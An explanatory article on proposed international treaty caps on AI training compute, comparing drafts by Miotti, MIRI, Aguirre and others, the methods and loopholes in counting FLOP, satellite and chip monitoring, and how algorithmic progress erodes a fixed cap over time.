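# Limits on training compute in AI treaties and their effect on the variety of AI development

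## What a treaty limit on training compute is, and who has proposed one

A treaty limit on training compute forbids anyone in the signatory states from training an artificial intelligence (AI) system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties around such a limit since 2023, most of them because they fear that companies will build AI that nobody can control. Their proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force.

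### Training, post-training and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The result is a model. Developers usually then train the model further, which is called post-training. They may use reinforcement learning, for example, in which a computer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Inference is the use of the model to compute an answer, with the weights unchanged. It also takes computation, and developers can often improve a model's answers by letting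 it compute for longer, a practice known as inference scaling.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of these steps used to train it. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Among the main proposed bans, the strictest threshold is 10^24 FLOP and the loosest is 10^27. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros) operations a second, without pausing, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day and 10^27 in a little over three years. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

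*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, notes that researchers disagree about which stages a limit should count. Some would count only the first, large round of training, and others would add post-training or even inference.

### Why anyone would count arithmetic

Treaty proposals limit training compute because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for danger. The treaty text in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes compute as a "proxy for the model's capabilities". The evidence that compute tracks capability comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want other measures alongside compute because this pattern is not guaranteed to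 continue. Compute is chosen partly because the alternatives have problems of their own. The quality of training data has no standard measure, model architecture is hard to quantify, and the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet are hard to predict.

A limit on training compute has one advantage over testing because developers can apply it before a model exists. Anyone planning a large training run has to reserve chips for a known length of time, so they can work out the total compute in advance. Tests of what a model can do are possible only once the model exists. These tests are also immature. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has cautioned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty drafter who wants to forbid something before anyone has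 built it has few alternatives to a compute limit.

The other advantage of limiting compute is that it depends on physical hardware. The most detailed of the drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would most likely kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that frontier AI takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips. The supply chain for these chips is very narrow. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, NVIDIA designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes. Inspectors can monitor a handful of factories much more easily than the spread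 of ideas, since a better training algorithm can be sent by email.

Compute is easy to monitor at very large sites but harder to monitor at smaller ones, so how easily a violation can be detected depends on how many chips it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a classifier for satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips) but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four is a tiny sample, but the classifier missed them because data centres below that size don't need the large cooling towers that make bigger ones recognisable. Ownership records are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

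### Caps and trigger thresholds

A compute threshold in a legal text can be one of two kinds, which people mix up. A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute. A trigger threshold imposes duties on training that reaches it, such as reporting or getting approval, but does not by itself forbid anything.

The well-known compute thresholds in existing law all trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as one that carries "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required reporting above 10^26 FLOP, until his successor revoked it. A company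 could train a model with a hundred times the threshold compute under any of these rules, as long as it met the requirements.

A single threshold quoted in this literature can therefore be ambiguous. For instance, Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti's draft treaty at 10^21 FLOP, which is where its regulation starts, but its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP.

### The main proposals

The table lists five draft bans and one treaty without a fixed ban. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is the source of the figures for *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues; Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025); and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

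| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Duties begin at | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP (regulation) | AGI and superintelligence before anyone can control them; misuse; an AI arms race |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Superintelligence, and on the way to it any AI that could automate AI research |
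| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Superintelligence before the world is ready for it |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | AGI and superintelligence |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No fixed ban; auditors can have a model's development paused | A number for public institutes to set | Loss of control, other malfunctions, malicious use |

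Miotti's draft is the bluntest. Its second article bans the development, deployment, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Read literally, the article would have outlawed GPT-4, which a great many people were already using when the draft appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to an estimate that MIRI cites, it was the first model above 10^25 FLOP. The article also prohibits AGI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used, so the compute limit is meant to make that vaguer prohibition enforceable.

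The MIRI draft sets the same limit of 10^24 FLOP but applies it only to new training, so states could keep using the AI they have. Scher and colleagues mention two near-frontier models of 2025 that are slightly above the limit, DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP). The ban would immediately prevent anyone from training models with that much compute again. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

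Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban on training above 10^25, the same threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties. MIRI gives an estimate of about 30 models trained above 10^25 by 2025. The EU rule allows such models if their developers meet the extra duties, whereas a ban at that level would have prohibited all of them.

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay leave a hundred times more room, up to 10^27, and require a licence from 10^25. (Both also limit the speed of computing clusters, in FLOP/s.)

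Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a "conditional treaty". Above a compute threshold, government AI safety institutes would audit each model during training, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused, so crossing the threshold can lead to a ban on an individual model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold. They think the institutes are better placed to choose a number, revise it, and add other measures if compute turns out to be a poor guide. This makes the treaty more flexible but also more dependent on the audits, and the same review describes model evaluation as a science that cannot yet give valid and comprehensive answers.

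The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, in good part because their drafters want to prevent different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI capabilities roughly where they are now, well before any AI can do AI research by itself. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they believe such a system would kill everyone, so they set their limit low to leave a wide margin. Aguirre also wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence, but in the subtitle of his essay he promises to explain what to build instead, and his limit of 10^27 leaves plenty of room for that.

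Purpose does not fully explain the differences between these limits, because people with much the same fear have made different guesses about how much margin they need. Miotti wrote the 2023 draft and is also the first-named author of *A Narrow Path*, which sets its ban a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues group Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's plans with their own as plans to prevent superintelligence before humanity is ready, yet the limits in those two plans are ten and a thousand times higher. The duties in the MIRI draft also begin at a threshold a thousand times lower than the licences in *A Narrow Path*, so the gap does not come from comparing one draft's ban with another's licensing rule.

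### One path or several

Each draft ban sets a compute limit that was chosen in a particular year and would govern AI research for years afterwards. A fixed limit could cause lock-in, where an early choice makes later alternatives impractical or illegal. If today's large models stay in use while nobody may train a larger one, a limit near the present frontier could preserve the lead of developers who reached it before the deadline, and newcomers may find that lead hard to close. However, AI development already follows something close to a single path. The leading systems come from deep learning with better algorithms and ever more chips, so a limit on compute might push researchers to look for other approaches.

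A limit on training compute might shrink or enlarge "development diversity", the variety of methods, kinds of system, developers and countries in AI development. Its effect is easier to judge by looking at each of these four aspects separately.

Methods are ways of making a system capable, such as a larger first round of training, more post-training, longer inference or a better algorithm. A cap on training compute limits the first round of training most and may not limit longer inference at all.

 

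AI systems divide roughly into general-purpose models and narrow tools. The MIRI draft would restrict research towards more capable general-purpose systems but expressly permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

Developers are the companies, universities, public laboratories and individuals who build AI. A ban at 10^27 FLOP affects only those who can afford enormous training runs. The MIRI draft would also affect much smaller developers, because it would move any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. MIRI estimates that such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025 and compares its size to what a well-funded university lab owns. Countries matter because they host AI development and hold votes. In the same draft, an Executive Council decides by unanimity, and its first members, perhaps its only ones, are the United States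 and China.

The four aspects can change independently. For example, a limit could let fifty universities compete with the largest companies but leave all of them building the same sort of small language model. Each clause also raises the question of whether the parties could still respond to new risks and technologies, because variety is worth little if they cannot act on a danger the drafters did not foresee.

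### The politics at the end of 2026

Governments are far from agreeing on a numerical limit. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for coordination on the speed of AI progress. That weekend, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), while China's leader Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi to offer developing economies a China-led open-source AI network. Hsiao adds that Amodei himself concedes a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable. Some American politicians want to go much further than pacing. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US,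 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The US and China agreed in September to talk about AI. The official wordings in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a further exchange by November. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, but VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. None of the announced commitments limits training compute. In MIRI's sketch of a path to the agreement it proposes, the two countries set up communication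 channels early, then give advance notice of major training runs, and only then start negotiating verifiable limits on training.

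## Measuring training compute and choosing the number

A treaty that limits training compute must define what counts toward the limit, because the same model can fall above or below 10^24 FLOP depending on what the parties agree to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, which is the first and largest round of training. They leave out earlier test runs and all post-training.

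### Two ways of counting

Engineers can calculate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The calculation from the model needs two quantities. One is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights. The other is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes six in total:

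training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain how to count compute under the EU's AI Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A common rule of thumb for minimizing error with a fixed amount of compute is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute in FLOP is then 120 times the square of the number of parameters. At 10^24 FLOP, this gives a model with about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens. At 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require approval, it gives about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. A limit a hundred times higher therefore allows a model only ten times larger.

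Developers often train a smaller model on more text than this rule of thumb suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. One language model in the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. With 36 trillion tokens, a limit of 10^24 would allow about 4.6 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion under the rule of thumb. Under a cap, developers can still choose between a large model with short training and a small one with long training.

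The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so applying the formula to their total parameter count would overstate their compute.

To count from the hardware, engineers multiply four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For example, the Commission estimates the compute of a model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of use on H100 chips. It multiplies that time by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

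MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the same method confirms this. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and numbers in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion FP8 operations per second, so 16 of them at 50% utilisation perform 1.58 × 10^16 per second. Dividing 10^24 by that gives 63 million seconds, or 731 days. With 16-bit numbers (FP16), however, an H100 runs half as fast, so the same training would take four years.

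Having two methods helps inspectors, because they can compare the results. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, list this comparison among the possible ways to verify a developer's declaration. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) adds a cruder check for rented chips. The total compute that a customer used is an upper bound on any single training run, even if the cloud company has no idea what the customer was running. (A customer who rents from several companies would defeat this check unless the companies pooled their records.)

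Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, based on October 2025 rental prices for NVIDIA's B200 chips and again assuming FP8 and 50% utilisation. The estimate therefore leaves out salaries and failed attempts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, which is the same price per operation.

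The table applies these assumptions to the thresholds in the main proposals. The model sizes are based on an assumed ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, and the costs are MIRI's estimate scaled in proportion to training compute.

| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 180 billion | 1 | $10,000 |
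| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 580 billion | 12 | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 120 | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1,200 | $10 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 120,000 | $1 billion |

### What counts towards the total

Heim and Koessler made an early case for compute thresholds in 2024, arguing in part that compute is quantifiable and that outsiders can verify it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) quote that argument and show how much it leaves unresolved. They worry that developers will exploit any gap in the accounting. Existing guidance covers thresholds that trigger duties, where a miscount leads to too much or too little oversight, whereas under a ban the same miscount determines whether a model is allowed at all.

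**Number format.** If a treaty counted an FP8 operation as half an operation, a developer could switch from FP16 to FP8 and perform twice as many operations under the same limit. The European Commission avoids this by counting operations in all formats equally. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the raw total and the FP16 equivalent, so a 32-bit operation would presumably count as more than one. President Biden's executive order covered "integer or floating-point operations". A treaty that mentions only floating-point operations could leave out training that uses whole-number (integer) operations.

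Developers often train models on synthetic data, such as text that another model has generated. The Commission requires them to count the compute used to generate this data, including the compute used for any data they discard.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If a developer generates all its training text with a model as large as the new one and keeps a tenth of it, each training token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, the largest model that can be trained on 20 tokens per parameter then shrinks from 91 billion parameters to 44 billion. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Generating text doesn't optimise parameters, so the developer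 could probably still train the larger model under that draft.

The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public data. Developers could exploit this exemption by publishing their data before using it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count open resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example in the previous six months.

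The Commission does not count compute that improved a model only through what people learnt from it, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment with synthetic data. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, because they think excluding discarded work encourages cheating.

Under a ban, whether failed runs count toward the compute limit would affect the variety of methods. If they count, a team trying an unfamiliar method has less compute left for its final model than a team repeating a known one. If they don't, a rich company can make fifty attempts just under the limit and keep the best. At least some of these attempts would count under the MIRI draft, because its definition of a training run includes large-scale searches in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings.

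In **distillation**, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues say that leaving the teacher's training out of the student's compute total is a loophole. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek partly distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training. They also cite the Commission's draft guidelines in support of counting the teacher's training, but the final version leaves it out. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead adjust the student's total for the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that it cuts compute by up to about ten times.

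The same model can be legal under one of these rules and illegal under another. Suppose a company trained a closed model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP before the treaty and now uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a student model on its outputs. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 2 × 10^23 plus the compute used to generate the outputs, which could well be legal under a cap of 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustment could raise the total to 2 × 10^24, and Casper and colleagues would count 4.2 × 10^24.

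Casper and colleagues exempt teacher models that were already openly available, so their rule would favour newcomers who learn from open models over companies that own strong closed ones. The Commission's rule would favour those companies instead, because they would have the best teachers and would not have to count the compute used to train them.

**Merged models.** Developers can combine existing models, for example by averaging their weights. Averaging takes hardly any computation, so monitoring chips would not reveal it. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the models being merged. Without such a rule, a developer could train several models just under the limit and merge them. Several companies could also do this together, which is why Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

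**Post-training of older models.** Many existing models exceed the strictest limits. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If a treaty counted new training toward a model's original total, nobody could legally adjust these models. The MIRI draft instead treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos provide a way to judge whether 10^23 is a lot. They look for the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model's general ability. In their data, a model's error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. The error varies randomly by about 1%, so they require a 2% reduction to be confident that the improvement is real. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. They would therefore count fine-tuning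 (post-training on specially prepared data) only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several combined.

For DeepSeek-R1, 15% of the training compute would be about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's limit is much stricter, at 2.5% of that model's compute, but it could still allow significant improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

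The MIRI draft also has a gap here, because it limits each post-training run but states no rule for adding successive runs together. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Sixteen H100s could complete a run just under that size about every week, and a hundred such runs on the same model would total almost 10^24 FLOP. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a different gap. It counted fine-tuning only if the original model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could have started from a smaller model and added as much fine-tuning as it liked.

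Casper and colleagues would exempt from the cap training that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if developers justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check. Without the exemption, a developer close to the cap would have to choose between making its model safer and making it more capable.

Any treaty also has to allow for errors in compute estimates. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, partly because developers make them before training ends. With that margin, a developer under a ban at 10^24 would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^23 to be sure of staying legal.

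### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

No one knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so MIRI can't derive its limit from that amount. Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises, but they can't reliably infer practical abilities from that error. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

MIRI calls its limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts. The monitored threshold is also a gamble, because it assumes that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

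One reason for a wide margin is that abilities can appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. That may be true, but it is only partly reassuring, because what matters in many dangerous tasks is whether the model succeeds.

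MIRI also expects methods to improve during the one or two years it imagines any agreement would need to take effect. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP then would be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, so part of the margin would already be gone.

Today's models may also be close to dangerous capabilities. MIRI did not think the frontier models of its time had such capabilities, but it noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated researchers especially worry MIRI because a ban on AI research would be much harder to verify if they spread widely. For these reasons, MIRI puts its limit below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two models slightly above the limit, would cost $4 million to $5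 million at MIRI's price, so the ban would forbid models that a medium-sized company could afford to train.

MIRI chose 10^22 as the monitored threshold so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident. That seems unlikely, since a run of that size would take 16 H100s a week.

But many small commercial models would cross it. The European Commission lists eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would require approval to train any of them.

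The MIRI draft could affect academics too. The European Commission's draft guidelines proposed 10^22 as the threshold for a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions of the guidelines. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. Some of that research would presumably need approval under the MIRI draft.

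### Too low or too high

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase catastrophic risk, and it acknowledges that a limit set too low would forgo a great deal of value. It still favours a low limit because it thinks setting the limit too high would be much worse. The parties can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, at least if they still agree with each other. But if a limit is too high and someone trains a dangerous model, lowering the limit does not remove the model. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

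Suppose raising a compute limit adds a probability p of a catastrophe with harm L, and the extra models this allows bring benefits V. The lower limit is better if p × L is greater than V. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe would kill everyone will assign L a huge value and choose the lower limit even if p is tiny.

This argument is powerful, but on its own it could also justify a limit of 10^23 or 10^20, so choosing a limit also requires evidence about p. The dozens of existing models above 10^24 have not caused a catastrophe, which suggests that p is very small at that scale with the methods of 2025. The case for a limit of 10^24 therefore depends mainly on how much those methods will improve.

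Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, but not for tracking a particular level of capability over the years, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that each level requires. This is a problem for any fixed treaty cap, which has to track a level of capability over the years. MIRI's answer is that its agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, which should keep the relationship between compute and capability more stable. That answer doesn't apply to a cap without research restrictions.

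Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* put their bans at 10^27 FLOP, and there is a serious case for a number that high, partly because violations are easier to see. A hundred-day run at 10^27 takes about 120,000 H100s, far more than there are in a data centre that satellites can already spot. A run of the same length at 10^24 takes only about 120, far fewer than in such a data centre. MIRI concedes that higher thresholds are easier to monitor in practice but decided not to give this much weight.

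A high limit also affects far fewer developers, since a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about a billion dollars at MIRI's price. Developers could keep training models of today's size and try more methods with them. Newcomers could still build models as large as those that existed before the treaty, which reduces the risk of lock-in.

A limit of 10^27 FLOP is nevertheless hard to defend as the only safeguard, because nobody can show that the range between 10^24 and 10^27 is safe. Both proposals deal with part of this range by requiring a licence from 10^25 FLOP. The safety of their higher limit therefore depends largely on whether the licensing authority can recognise a dangerous model, ideally before its training is complete. Current tests can't guarantee that. A drafter who trusts them has good reason to prefer 10^27, but others will want a ban much closer to MIRI's.

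## How better methods change what a fixed limit allows

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in 2025. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, less than 10^24 FLOP. But as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed both models. It would have limited how much compute developers could use, but they could still have trained better models with the same amount.

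Most researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. They measure it by how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If that compute falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to

10^24 / r^t

after t years to keep the most capable legal model where it was. The difficulty is that nobody knows r very well.

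### Estimates of the rate

The best-known figure, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted text. Their starting point was a scaling law:

prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Better methods are represented by factors that multiply N and D and grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a newer model counts as if it were larger and had seen more text. With the growth rates that best fitted the data, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of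 5 to 14 months.

That estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because it stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more recent models and measured practical abilities instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

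capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family differ in size but share algorithms and data. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who only wanted to stay at the same capability could therefore reduce ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

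The value of k comes from only twelve models, and results differ so much across the three families that the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50. Even so, the same equation gives a useful estimate of a treaty's effect. If nobody could increase training compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 at the recent frontier. A cap would therefore slow progress by a little under half, and developers would need about three and a half years to make a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

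Both studies mainly concern the contribution of better methods to progress, but a drafter who wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach needs to know how soon after somebody builds a model others can match it with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure this directly. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which lines are most trustworthy gives a factor of about 60.

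The individual lines range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a similar score and, on Epoch AI's estimate, used roughly a tenth of the compute. That gap reflects Grok 3's inefficiency, not a tenfold improvement in methods within a week. When a commenter objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and one other model, the author removed both and still got a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of 44. The commenter still doubted the method but agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. The author's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

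One pair of models in the MIRI post shows what this would mean for a cap. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took nearly 10^25 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, the same company released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on benchmarks after only 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 would have banned the older, weaker model and allowed the newer one. (The newer model does need many more tokens to reach its answers, so some of the saving in training came back as a cost in use.)

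Epoch AI's review of these and other estimates finds error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, describes the evidence as shoddy. One statistical model, for example, assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false and could make progress look much faster than it is. The author's best guess is 10 times a year, probably between 2 and 50, counting all training compute, including post-training.

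### Two years under a fixed cap

The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its training times use MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. The last column gives the time until a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today could be trained with 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Cap after two years, to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to train up to it | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
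|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 81 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 20 days | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 5 hours | 1.1 |

The MIRI draft treaty bars anyone from owning more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, someone could train a model as good as today's 10^24 FLOP models without asking for approval in about four years, or in less than two if the yearly gain is 16 times. A treaty without MIRI's restrictions on algorithm research would have to rely on lowering its compute limit.

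Higher caps have the same problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, they make up the thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest proposed caps in under four years. A country bound by the strictest cap could then legally train models as capable as those the loosest cap would allow today.

The catch-up rates don't support that last kind of calculation, because they describe how quickly developers reproduce existing models, often with help from the model they are copying. At 16 or 60 times a year, developers under the cap would soon match the best models from before the treaty. They would then have no better model to catch up with, because the cap would have prevented anyone from building one, and further progress would depend on new ideas.

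### Whether methods would keep improving

All these rates come from years in which developers kept adding compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to think that methods would improve more slowly under a cap. They trained small language models with one modern component swapped out at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test raised the total to less than 100. According to the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, better methods should have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly the same period.

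Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they compared designs at different scales. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running memory of it. The transformer, the design behind today's models, then replaced them. In these experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. The advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they find that switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, close to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together cut it by a factor of 2.6.

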